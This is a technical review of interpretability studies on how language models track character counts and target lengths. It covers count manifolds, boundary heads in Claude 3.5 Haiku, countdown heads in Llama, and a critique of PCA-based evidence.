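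Size alone doesn't explain which models can predict line breaks. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of them, while Pythia-410m, less than a third the size, predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that training data made the difference, because some collections contain more text with fixed line widths. That is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it because the two families also encode position differently. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, while Pythia uses RoPE. Size does matter within the Pythia family, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 63.8% between the two smaller models.

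The accuracy figures cover only the places where a break was due, so a model that predicted a line break after every word would score 100%.

In all seven models, the probe did best at a layer beyond the first two, usually in layers 3 to 6. In Haiku, a linear fit reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. The open models may build the count more slowly, but layer numbers are hard to compare between models of different depths, and the two studies used different texts and widths.

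A model's probe score doesn't always match how well it breaks lines. Pythia-160m had a probe score of 0.74 but missed most of the breaks. Gemma-3-4B scored only 0.49, yet every model in its family predicted at least 63.9% of them. A linear probe can underestimate how well a model represents the count if the model stores it on a strongly curved manifold, and a model that represents the count well can still fail at a later step.

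Because every line has the same width, these scores also don't show whether a layer contains the elapsed count or the remaining distance. The Haiku study avoided this problem by mixing line widths.

T-Tech also looked at features from public sparse dictionaries. Many respond most strongly at an intermediate count, such as 62 characters for one Llama feature and 69 for one Gemma-2 feature. The top 20 features peaked at counts spread over almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma-2, the selected features reproduced the curve of average activations well, so these models seem to represent position with a set of overlapping features, as Haiku does. T-Tech did not delete or replace the activations, so it did not test whether the models use them to break lines.

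### Does the helix show a mechanism?

T-Tech tried to explain the shape of the curve by measuring how it turns. For each character count, the researchers plotted the average activation on the first two principal components and measured its angle around the centre. They fitted a straight line to these angles and calculated that a full turn would take about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, close to the line width of 150. T-Tech connects this to work on models that do arithmetic by rotating numbers like the hands of a clock.

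PCA produces waves from almost any data that changes smoothly, so a period that matches the line width may not show that the model has adapted to the width. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this problem in neuroscience in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*: smooth recordings can yield oscillating components even when nothing in the brain oscillates. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that PCA also turns random walks into regular curves whose turning points may mean nothing. It treats a turn in such a plot as meaningful only because a separate measure of performance shows the same trend.

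Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the curve mathematically. They were studying votes in the US House of Representatives, where a plot of the members formed two horseshoes, one for each party. In their model, the members of a party stand in order along a line from 0 to 1, and similarity falls exponentially with distance. The first two components at position $x$ are then approximately

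$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x - \tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39\,(x - \tfrac12)\big)$$

The first completes a little over half a wave between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the second completes about one wave. Plotting the two against each other gives a horseshoe that goes most of the way around its centre.

We can apply T-Tech's fit to this kind of curve, using 150 ordered points where points $i$ and $j$ have similarity $e^{-|i-j|/L}$ and $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls. With $L = 150$, the components are the two above. The table compares the results for two values of $L$ with T-Tech's measurements.

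| Curve | Fitted period | $R^2$ of the fit | Average turn per character | Variation in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered points, $L = 150$ | 179 | 0.98 | 1.6° | 78% |
| Ordered points, $L = 7.5$ | 156 | 0.98 | 1.9° | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 154.7 | 0.98 | 1.94° | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 154.2 | 0.98 | 1.90° | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 155.1 | 0.93 | 1.76° | 93.9% |
| GPT-2 | 177.1 | 0.89 | 1.82° | 78.8% |

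The points with $L = 7.5$ give almost exactly the same period, fit and turn as Llama, although they involve no line breaks, target width or counting mechanism. The period is near 150 because there are 150 points. GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, since its fitted period is also in this range even though it rarely predicts the breaks.

The last column shows that Llama's first three components hold 97% of the variation, compared with 28% for the artificial points, so Llama's activations change much more smoothly. The exponential formula is therefore a poor description of Llama's activations as a whole, but it still shows that a period of 155 on lines of 150 characters is not evidence for a clock-like mechanism.

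Similar curves appear in much simpler systems. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which have no attention heads and learn only from how often words occur near each other. They proved that if this frequency depends only on the distance between two items, such as two years, each principal component is a wave. The slow waves produce the overall curve, and the faster ones produce the ripples. They found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. Their theory concerns words for dates and places, not character counts, but it shows that a rippled curve can come from regular statistics alone.

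None of this makes the count manifold an illusion, since PCA didn't create the similarity between neighbouring counts, and in Haiku the ringing also appears in probes and features, which the researchers found without PCA. But the plot is weak evidence about how the model uses the curve. One way to get stronger evidence is to look for structure that smoothness can't explain. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) does this with a network trained on nuclear physics, where the components separate even proton numbers from odd ones. For Haiku, the stronger evidence comes from the substitution test and from heads that shift the curve along itself to compare the count with a line width.

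Another test is to change the range of counts. The period should stay the same on longer lines if it comes from a fixed mechanism, but grow with the range if PCA produces it. T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the helix matters for behaviour, using Llama-3.1-8B and lines of up to 300 characters. They trained a small addition to the model to move its count representation towards an ideal helix, without training it on where the line breaks should go. The average error in placing a break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6. A better helix went along with better line breaking but can't fully explain it, because patching the improved geometry into the original model did not recover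 the improvement. The training must also have changed something outside the dimensions it targeted.

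## How heads compare the count with a line width

To decide when to break a line, a model has to work out how far the character count is from the line width. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads do this by rotating the count manifold so that it lines up with a similar curve for line width.

### Where Haiku stores the line width

Haiku stores the count and the line width at different tokens. Each token on a line holds the count so far, and the line-break token holds the length of the line it ends. Line breaks have their own set of features for line length, and each feature responds to a range of lengths. Gurnee and colleagues hadn't expected to find the width only at line breaks, which is one reason their early probing went badly.

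The heads that measure finished lines seem to work much like those that count the current line, but the two sets only partly overlap. This is probably because the counting heads use the last line break as an attention sink, which needs some adjustment when the current token is also a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues found the comparison in an attribution graph, which shows which features raise or lower others on a single prompt, here the aluminum prompt. In the graph, features at the previous line break fed into features that predict a new one. The researchers then broke down the attention scores behind this connection. The most important key feature responds to a previous line of 40–60 characters, and the most important query feature responds to a current count of 35–50. This led them to a boundary head, which attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full.

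### Matching a count to a slightly larger width

To see what the boundary head compares, the researchers trained 150 probes for line width in addition to their 150 probes for character count. They measured the cosine similarity between the two sets in the residual stream, then measured it again after multiplying the count probes by the head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix.

In the residual stream, each count is most similar to the width of the same size, but the similarity never exceeds about 0.25. Inside the boundary head, each count is most similar to a slightly larger width, and the similarity reaches about 1. A random head from the same layer shows almost no pattern, so not just any query and key matrices would produce this match.

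A small invented example gives the same figures. Let the model represent a count $i$ as a point at $2i$ degrees on a circle. It represents a width $k$ as a point at $2k$ degrees on another circle, which lies mostly in two other dimensions:

$$\text{count } i: (\cos 2i^\circ,\ \sin 2i^\circ,\ 0,\ 0)$$

$$\text{width } k: (0.25\cos 2k^\circ,\ 0.25\sin 2k^\circ,\ 0.97\cos 2k^\circ,\ 0.97\sin 2k^\circ)$$

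The similarity of the two vectors is $0.25\cos(2(k-i)^\circ)$, which is highest when the count equals the width. Now let the key matrix keep only the last two entries. The query matrix keeps only the first two and rotates them forward by 10°, or five characters. The similarity becomes

$$\cos\big(2(k - i - 5)^\circ\big)$$

For a width of 50:

| Count | Characters remaining | Similarity in the stream | Similarity in the head |
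|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.192 | 0.866 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.235 | 0.985 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.246 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.985 |

For a width of 80, the same similarities appear 30 characters later than for a width of 50. One fixed rotation therefore works for lines of any width. RoPE also makes attention scores depend on a difference, but it rotates by token position. Here the angles come from character counts that earlier heads wrote into the residual stream.

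The peak in the table is broad, since the similarity is still 0.866 with 20 characters to go. Haiku's count manifold has about six dimensions, and the extra dimensions can sharpen the peak. Suppose the model adds two more circles, on which the points move two and three times as fast, and the head rotates them by 20° and 30°. With 20 characters remaining, the average similarity over the three circles is $(\cos 30^\circ + \cos 60^\circ + \cos 90^\circ)/3 = 0.46$, while the peak is still 1.

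This only works if a single matrix can slide the whole curve along itself. Such a matrix exists when the curve consists of circles, because each circle turns in its own plane. A curve that bends irregularly, like those in the simulation of points that attract and repel each other, generally has no such matrix. Haiku's curve is close to one made of circles. Gurnee and colleagues approximated it with circles and captured at most 10% less of the variation than PCA, which captures the most possible with the same number of dimensions.

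The rotation preserves the curve's ringing, so a count also has some similarity to widths far from the right one. The softmax mostly suppresses the effect of these similarities. If the right width has a similarity of 1 and a wrong one has 0.2, multiplying both by 10 before the softmax gives the right one about 3,000 times the weight.

The same rotation can also work for other separators, such as double line breaks or the vertical bars in a table. The QK circuit detects when the line is nearly full, and the OV circuit separately copies the type of separator.

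### Why a single number gives no peak

Suppose the model instead represented each count $i$ and each width $k$ as a single number. The attention score would then be their product. For a width of 50, counts of 30, 45 and 50 would score 1,500, 2,250 and 2,500. For a width of 80, a count of 45 would score higher, at 3,600, even though 35 characters remain instead of 5. If the head first rescaled and shifted both numbers, the score would be $(ai + b)(ck + d)$. For any fixed width, this is a straight line in $i$, so it can't rise to a peak at a chosen distance and then fall.

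Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason for the curved representation, but it isn't decisive because a head may not need a peak. If the stream also contains a constant, the query can be $(i, 1)$ and the key $(1, -k)$, giving a score of $i - k$ that rises steadily to zero at the end of the line. An attention sink with a fixed score of −5 would get more weight than the line break until five characters remained, and less after that. A better reason for the curve is that it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable.

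### Several heads for one distance

A boundary head's output depends mainly on how much it attends to the line break. More attention makes the output larger but barely changes its direction, so the output moves along nearly a straight line. Each head's attention peaks at a particular distance and falls on either side, so two different distances can give the same output. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads responds about equally to 5 and to 17 characters remaining.

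A second head with a different preferred distance resolves this. The table gives invented attention weights for two heads that write in directions at right angles:

| Characters remaining | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

Head A can't distinguish 0 from 10, or 15 from 20. Head B can't distinguish 0 from 5, or 10 from 20. The sum differs in every row, and the steps between rows are fairly even.

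After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must be others, and they found three in the same layer. Other layers have similar sets, usually of about three heads. The rotations differ in direction and size. One head leaves counts and widths aligned, another matches counts to larger widths, and a third matches them to smaller ones.

Probes trained to predict the number of characters remaining, up to 39, give directions along which each head's output can be measured. The three heads' outputs change most over different but overlapping ranges: head 0's at 0–10 and 15–20 characters remaining, head 1's at 10–20, and head 2's at 5–15. The sum of these outputs forms a curve with evenly spaced points, and two dimensions account for 92% of its variation. Because of the even spacing, a later layer can distinguish 8 characters from 9 about as easily as 18 from 19.

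### Removing and replacing the estimate

Deleting these two dimensions sharply raised the loss where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also repeated their substitution test on the aluminum prompt, using the averages for characters remaining. The probability of a line break changed with the number they substituted.

This substitution is good evidence that later layers read the remaining distance from this small subspace, though it again covers only one prompt. It is less direct evidence about the rotation. The published interventions change one input to the comparison (the count) and its output (the remaining distance), but not the width stored at a line break. Researchers could test the comparison itself by replacing a stored width of 50 with one of 80 and checking whether the boundary heads begin attending 30 characters later. For now,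 the case for the rotation rests on the heads' weights and their attention in real text, which agree.

### The decision on the aluminum prompt

The last line of the prompt has used 42 of its 50 characters, leaving 8, and the next word needs 10. About a third of the way through the model, boundary features respond to the approaching end of the line, whatever the next word is. In much later layers, the model combines these features with its prediction of that word.

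The most influential feature in the attribution graph is a break predictor, which activates only when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space. Its two largest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for producing the word "aluminum". The break predictor makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Haiku also has break suppressors, which activate when the next word only just fits. Some features of both kinds also lower the probability of long tokens in general. This makes sense because a shorter token is more likely to fit on the line if the model's prediction of the next word or the break is wrong.

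Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model, once for each number of characters remaining and once for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15, to study how the two quantities combine. The two sets of averages lie in nearly orthogonal directions, with only moderate curvature. With these directions as axes and 8 characters remaining, "aluminum." is at (8, 10) and "tin." is at (8, 5). The straight line where the two numbers are equal separates the words that need a break from the words that fit.

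If the next word's length and the number of characters remaining were encoded in the same direction, only their sum would be available to the model. A 10-character word with 8 characters remaining and an 8-character word with 10 remaining would both give 18, although only the second fits.

On real text, a separating plane calculated from these averages had an AUC of 0.91. This means that if we pick at random one place where a break is due and one where it isn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions. Others arise because the researchers used the word that actually came next, which Haiku may not have predicted.

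The plane can't be the full decision rule, because it uses the length of the next token rather than the whole word. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes several tokens, and the first may fit on the line even when the whole word doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must do something more to handle such words, but they couldn't identify it.

Haiku also doesn't seem to account for the length of every possible next word. Suppose that without a line limit it would give "aluminum" a 60% probability and "tin" 40%, but only "tin" fits on the line. An ideal predictor would move the 60% to the line break and leave "tin" at 40%. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions on the same text without line breaks, and the two sets differed too much to fit this rule. However, removing the line breaks also changes the format of the text, which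 could itself affect the predictions.

### What the line-wrapping study left unexplained

The largest open question is how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives recent lines more weight. The longest line is the better estimate in strictly wrapped text, because no line can exceed the limit.

The aluminum prompt doesn't distinguish between these rules, because they all leave fewer than the ten characters that "aluminum." needs. The two lines before the last one have 49 and 47 characters, so 7 characters remain if the width is taken from the longest line, 6 if it is an equal average, and 5 if it is taken from the most recent line. A better test would put a short line just before the current one. If earlier lines had 50 characters, the last one had 38 and the current count were 36, the longest line would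 leave 14 characters and the most recent line only 2.

One family of features suggests that the model somehow combines information from different lines. These features respond at line breaks, according to how many characters short of the limit the line ended. To detect that a line ended early, the model has to compare its length with a width it got from elsewhere. This helps it predict the next word, which must have been too long for the remaining space. In the Gettysburg Address wrapped to 40 characters, the fourth line has 37, so the next word, "men", must have at least three letters.

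Gurnee and colleagues also didn't study how the model handles uncertainty in its count, documents whose line width changes partway through, or several likely next words of different lengths. How it handles special cases such as footnote commands and web links inside a line is also an open question.

It is also unclear how many other models have boundary heads. T-Tech found count curves in several open models but didn't look for heads that compare the count with a line width.

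### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar geometry in other ordered quantities, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They measured how deeply a token is nested in brackets, how far a line of Python code is indented, a token's row and column in a table, and the size of a number as a power of ten. The table gives the highest twist score of any head. This score measures how much the head's query matrix changes the relative distances between values.

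| Quantity | Values | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Power of ten | 0–8 | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

Qwen has high scores for both indentation and numbers, but the scores seem to reflect different behavior. The heads that twist strongly for indentation mostly keep the levels in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, while those that twist strongly for numbers lose the order, with correlations of 0.23 or less. Bassi and Tomar conclude that only the indentation heads behave like the ones in Haiku.

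Even that similarity is loose, because with six levels, a rank correlation of 0.77 is consistent with an order such as 1, 2, 0, 3, 5, 4. The twist score is also inconclusive, since it is zero for a pure rotation and doesn't take the keys into account.

The low scores for brackets are also hard to interpret. Bassi and Tomar suggest that heads have nothing to rearrange because the bracket character itself reveals the depth, but the same closing bracket can occur at any depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while the average for depth 0 was different. The model may mainly represent whether a token is inside any brackets, and a head that preserves this distinction will have a low twist.

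It isn't clear why Qwen's scores are so much higher. Bassi and Tomar mention RoPE as a possible reason, but Gemma 2 also uses RoPE. They also found that twist is higher across Qwen's heads in general, rather than in a few specialised ones, which suggests a difference in the residual stream. A single average that lies far from all the others could explain this. It would dominate the distances in the stream, and any head insensitive to its direction would seem to twist strongly. Such an outlier would also explain why the first principal component's share of the variation for indentation jumps to nearly 100% in Qwen's middle layers. But the same jump occurs for table rows, where the twist is low, so this can't be the whole explanation.

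In their patching test, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activation along the three main directions for each quantity with that of a token with a different value. This patching lowered a probe's accuracy on indentation in Qwen from 90% to 38%, while patching random directions had almost no effect. To find out whether Qwen, and not just the probe, uses those directions when it writes code, researchers could patch the indentation level and check whether the model starts its next line with a different number of spaces.

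### Weekdays and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Language models represent weekdays and months on circles, so the model could instead have started at August and rotated halfway round.

Patching between tasks showed this. Copying the result of a sum such as "6+8=" into questions about months, weekdays or hours at layer 18 made the model give the matching answer at least 40% of the time. Copying in the other direction, from a month question into a sum, produced the expected number or that number plus 100 in over 60% of cases. Probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was there by layer 18.

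This is consistent with the finding in Haiku, because a boundary head always detects the same difference, so its weights can contain the rotation. "Six months after" requires a rotation that depends on the number in the question, which a fixed matrix can't provide. The result shows that a circle in a model's activations isn't enough evidence that the model computes by rotating it.

A circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B seems to represent the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the model's weekday activation in equal steps around a circle fitted through the seven weekday averages. At an early layer, the model's predictions hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, about as much as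 phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart.

Haiku's count manifold is less open to this objection because it passes through 150 average activations, each for a count that occurs in text. But the substitution tests only moved activations to those averages, so they don't show whether equal steps along the curve have equal effects. Gupta and colleagues' method could measure this.

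The closest parallel to the boundary heads is a set of heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on another task that involves length. These heads' queries for the current position match keys for a target length in much the same way.

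## How heads count down to a target length in Llama

Three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compare the current position with a target length, and their combined output grows as the target gets closer. Dunefsky and colleagues, who published this finding in July 2026, call these "countdown heads". They first studied prompts that state the length, then checked whether the model uses the same mechanism when it must infer the length from context. By early December 2026, no other group appeared to have published a replication or a reply.

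### Ten words, ending in "telescope"

The task is to write a sentence of a set number of words, ending in a given word. For ten words and "telescope", one answer is "She watched the moons of Jupiter through her brass telescope."

When the last word is fixed, the remaining distance matters well before the end of the sentence. A model that only had to stop after ten words could write almost anything until the last few, but if the tenth word must be "telescope", the earlier words have to lead up to it. For example, if "through" is the seventh word, three words remain, so "her brass telescope" fits and "the lens of a telescope" doesn't. Researchers can therefore look for the remaining distance at several positions in each sentence.

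Short word targets seem to be among the easier length instructions for Llama models. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) tested LLaMA 3 on summaries and found that it met word targets relatively well but met token and character targets much less often. Errors grew with the target length, while the length of the source document made little difference.

The countdown heads are evidence that Llama keeps some measure of length, at least over short distances, although Xie and Lee doubted that models can keep a reliable internal count. Llama could still use that measure unreliably.

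### Following the target length to layer 18

In a prompt that asks for a 10-word sentence, the target length is stored at the token "-word", which follows the number. Only this token or a later one can hold the information that the sentence should have ten words, because the number could also begin "10-year-old" and the causal mask prevents its position from attending to what comes next.

Dunefsky and colleagues used patching to find out at which layers the target length reaches "-word" and at which layers the model uses it. They took the activation at "-word" from a prompt with one target length and put it into a run with another. The results indicate that the target length arrives around layer 4 and that layer 18 is the last to use it from that position.

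Patching can locate where the length reaches "-word" and where later tokens stop reading it from there, because the two prompts differ only in the requested length. In the earliest layers, "-word" is the same token in both prompts and has not yet received the number, so swapping its activation changes nothing important. Once the number has arrived, swapping the activation also swaps the target length. After the last layer that reads the length from "-word", the swap no longer changes the target length because the later tokens already have that information.

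Some head in layer 18 must therefore read the length from "-word". This narrows the search from the model's 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64) to the 64 in that layer.

Patching "-word" in the later layers doesn't rule out other routes. A head in an earlier layer could copy the length from "-word" to a later token in the prompt, where other heads could read it, and the patch wouldn't affect that copy.

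### Three heads that respond near the end

To find the heads that read the length, Dunefsky and colleagues plotted the attention-output norm from "-word" to every later token. Heads L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30 stood out.

Within one sentence, the norm from "-word" is proportional to the attention weight, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the value vector at "-word". The norm is more useful for comparing heads, because the constant of proportionality differs between them.

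Heads 24 and 30 respond most strongly when the current position reaches the target length. Head 28 peaks somewhat earlier. Because all three peak at or shortly before the target, their summed output rises towards the end of the sentence.

An invented example shows how a gradual match can produce a sharp rise. Let $r$ be the number of words left, and let heads 24 and 30 each give "-word" a score of

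$$8\cos(18^\circ \times r)$$

Head 28 uses $r - 1$ in place of $r$, so its score peaks one word earlier. An attention sink has a fixed score of 6, and tokens other than the sink and "-word" get no attention. Each head writes a vector whose length equals its attention to "-word", and the three vectors are at right angles to each other.

| Words left | Attention of heads 24 and 30 (each) | Attention of head 28 | Length of the summed output |
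|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

As the number of words left falls from four to two, the scores of heads 24 and 30 rise from 2.5 to 6.5, above the attention sink's score. After the softmax, their attention jumps from 3% to 62%. A head whose best match is at the target can therefore signal that the target is near a few words before reaching it.

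The direction of the sum also changes. With three words left, head 28 contributes almost three times as much as head 24, but at the end it contributes slightly less than head 24. A later layer could use this change in direction to distinguish distances at which the sum has nearly the same length.

### One key for all three heads

Heads 24 to 31 form one of Llama's groups that share a key-value head, so all three countdown heads use the same keys and values. Three heads chosen at random from the layer would all fall in one group about 1% of the time.

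The grouping therefore probably isn't a coincidence. Once training has produced a key that encodes the target length, any of the eight heads in the group can use it by learning a suitable query. The other five heads didn't stand out in the plots.

All three heads have the same key at "-word", so head 28 can peak earlier only if its queries differ. They also carry the same value from "-word", but each head has its own part of the output matrix $W_O$, so they can write that value to the residual stream in different directions.

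This also affects how much evidence the keys provide. If the keys for target lengths look similar in two tasks, that is one finding about one key-value head, not three findings that support each other.

### Where the heads get the current position

The queries have to encode how much of the sentence the model has written. Earlier heads could write a running count into the residual stream, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. RoPE could also supply the position. In Urrutia and colleagues' construction, the number of tokens to look back determines how far the query is rotated. If the target length determines the key's rotation instead, the key for a longer target will match a query later in the sentence.

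RoPE measures distance in tokens, so a head that relied on it alone would respond after too few words when a sentence contained many long words that take several tokens each. A head that read a word count from the residual stream would not make this error. Comparing ten-word sentences made of short words with ten-word sentences made of long ones would help distinguish the two mechanisms.

Older Llama models represent elapsed length in very early layers. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, asked models to summarise sentences and trained a probe to predict how many tokens of the summary the model had written. In Llama-2-7B, the probe achieved an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99 on the second layer's attention output across three prompt styles.

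They then tested whether this information affects output length. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, they trained a separate probe on each of the 5,120 entries in the second layer's attention output. They then multiplied the entries that predicted the count best by positive or negative factors. When the prompt gave the most detail about length, positive factors led to shorter summaries and negative factors to longer ones. Changing the entries that predicted the count worst made little difference.

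This is consistent with the model comparing an elapsed count with a target, since exaggerating the count should make it stop sooner. But positive factors did not shorten the summaries with the two less detailed prompts, and factors as large as 10 could disrupt the model in other ways. The probe also had a hidden layer and predicted tokens rather than words, so it is weak evidence that the model counts words.

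### When the prompt doesn't state a length

In the second set of experiments, the model had to infer the target length. Each prompt contained several strings of the same length, so the model could work out where the next one should end. The strings were in base64, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 looks almost random, so its content gives few clues that a string is about to end, whereas grammar and meaning often suggest that a sentence is.

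Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the model stores the length at the closing delimiters, the characters that mark the end of each string. They patched the activations at these delimiters from prompts with strings of length 10 to 24 into prompts with strings of length 30, 40 or 50. The model then predicted the end of the string at the shorter length.

This is good evidence about where the model stores an inferred length. The two ranges don't overlap, so an end at 15 can't come from the original strings. Because the source lengths varied, the experiment could also test whether the predicted end matched the patched length, and a general signal to stop early would not produce that match. Patching longer strings into shorter ones would be another useful test, since the model would have to continue past the point where all the visible strings ended.

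The delimiters work like line breaks in wrapped text, which store the length of the line they end. In both cases, the model has measured the unit's length by the time it reaches the closing token, and later tokens can attend to that token to retrieve the length.

The experiment also makes it less likely that RoPE alone explains the countdown. The closing delimiters all store the same length, but they are at different distances from the current token. A head that matched this length with the current token's distance from a delimiter could get the right answer from the most recent delimiter, but not from earlier ones.

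### Similar keys in three kinds of prompt

If Llama uses one mechanism for stated and inferred lengths, the keys for a given length should look similar in both cases. Dunefsky and colleagues compared keys from base64 strings, DNA sequences and prompts that state a number of words. Lengths in the different tasks were strongly related, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97.

Scores this high show that the tasks share an ordering of lengths, but the lengths don't have to match exactly to produce them. For example, the numbers 1 to 20 and their squares have an $r^2$ of 0.94, even though 20 is paired with 400. A correlation also doesn't change if every length in one task matches a length three greater in another.

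A stronger test would be to copy a length from one task to another. Similar patching between sums and month questions revealed a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, which Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes as a general-purpose addition module. To test the countdown heads, researchers could copy the key at "-word" from a 12-word prompt to the delimiters in a base64 prompt and see whether the string ends at 12. This would also show which unit the model counts, because 12 words, 12 tokens and 12 base64 characters are different amounts of text.

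### Matching positions with lengths

Dunefsky and colleagues found more direct evidence of how the heads work by measuring, for each countdown head, the centred cosine similarity between queries at each position and keys for each length.

In heads 24 and 30, the most similar pairs are those where the position roughly equals the length. In head 28, each position best matches a slightly longer length. This agrees with the output norms, since a head that matches position 8 with a length of 10 should respond before the end. Because the norms and similarities are different measurements, their agreement makes it more likely that the match controls the response.

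Away from the best match, the similarities show the same ringing as Haiku's character counts. A three-dimensional PCA plot shows the same structure, with the curve of keys for different lengths lying alongside the curve of queries for different positions.

### A search for countdowns in ordinary text

To test whether the model counts down in other situations, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the sentence task and ran them on a large collection of text. Each probe represents a distance from the end, such as two words. They made each one by averaging the attention output of layer 18 at that distance over many sentences and subtracting the average at all other positions.

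They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile (a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text), split into chunks of 368 tokens, and on 5,000 conversations between people and chatbots. At each token, they took the dot product of the probe and the layer's attention output, and kept texts where it was at least 1.0, a threshold they chose by judgment. They left out the first token of each chunk because its scores were abnormally high. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled the results, and the researchers then picked examples that interested them.

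| Example | What determines the length | How the model could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | A character limit | By recognising the text as a tweet |
| DNA sequences | The length of earlier sequences | From the sequences above |
| SHA-256 hashes | A fixed 64 characters | From the label "sha256" |
| Cells in text tables | The column width | From the row above |
| Haikus | Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | From the name of the form |
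| A series of coin tosses | A stated number of tosses | From earlier in the chatbot's answer |
| A rounded number | A stated number of digits | From the user's request |

The variety is striking because the probes came only from sentences with a set number of words, whereas a hash has no grammar or final word to plan for. In the rounding example, Llama read another model's calculation, and the probe tracked the number of tokens remaining. Each token holds up to three digits, so a 15-digit number takes as few as five.

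The DNA example from the search gave Dunefsky and colleagues the idea for the experiments with strings of equal length, in which they changed activations and observed the effect. For DNA and similar strings, the evidence for the claim therefore includes these interventions as well as a probe that responds in the right places.

Some of the other examples are harder to interpret, such as the countdown in tweets, which supposedly depends on a 280-character limit. Twitter's limit was 140 until November 2017, and most tweets are shorter than either limit. The Pile dates from 2020, so it can contain tweets from both periods. A model that counted down to 280 would often be wrong, and hashtags, links and signatures may be better cues to where a tweet ends.

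In the haiku, the probe for two words from the end responds most strongly at the line break before the last line, even though a five-syllable line usually has more than two words. Its response is negative at the line break after the first line. The probe may therefore represent something like "one more unit to go", where the unit is a line. That would still be a kind of countdown, but it differs from the comparison of word counts in the sentence experiments.

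### How much the examples can show

The examples show that the probes respond to countdown-like text outside the original task, but they don't show how often a strong response means that the model is counting down. If the Pile samples averaged one full chunk each, the search covered about 3.7 million tokens. Even if the probes responded strongly to only one token in 100,000 for an unrelated reason, there would be about 37 such tokens to choose examples from.

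A random sample of strong responses would give a better estimate. People could label a mix of these texts and texts that did not trigger the probe, without knowing the probe's scores, and count how many were close to a predictable end. Repeating this with a random direction in place of the probe would give a baseline.

Testing the probe on text with no target length would also help. In the sentence task, the second-to-last position is near a fixed final word, the end of a phrase and usually a full stop, and a probe built from these sentences may have learned to detect any of these. If it also responds near the end of ordinary sentences, it is detecting an expected end rather than a comparison with a target.

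Another limitation is that the probes use the summed output of all 64 heads in layer 18. The three countdown heads (24, 28 and 30) probably contribute much of the signal, because they distinguish distances from the end, as the probe does. But the probe's response to a tweet or a table could come from any of the other heads. Researchers could measure each head's contribution by taking the dot product of the probe with that head's output.

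The search also can't reveal other functions of the countdown heads, because it selects only texts that the probe classifies as similar to the original task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead looked at where a head is active across ordinary text. They found that one of the heads that measure line width in Haiku does three unrelated things. It attends from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1, though among years it responded strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986.

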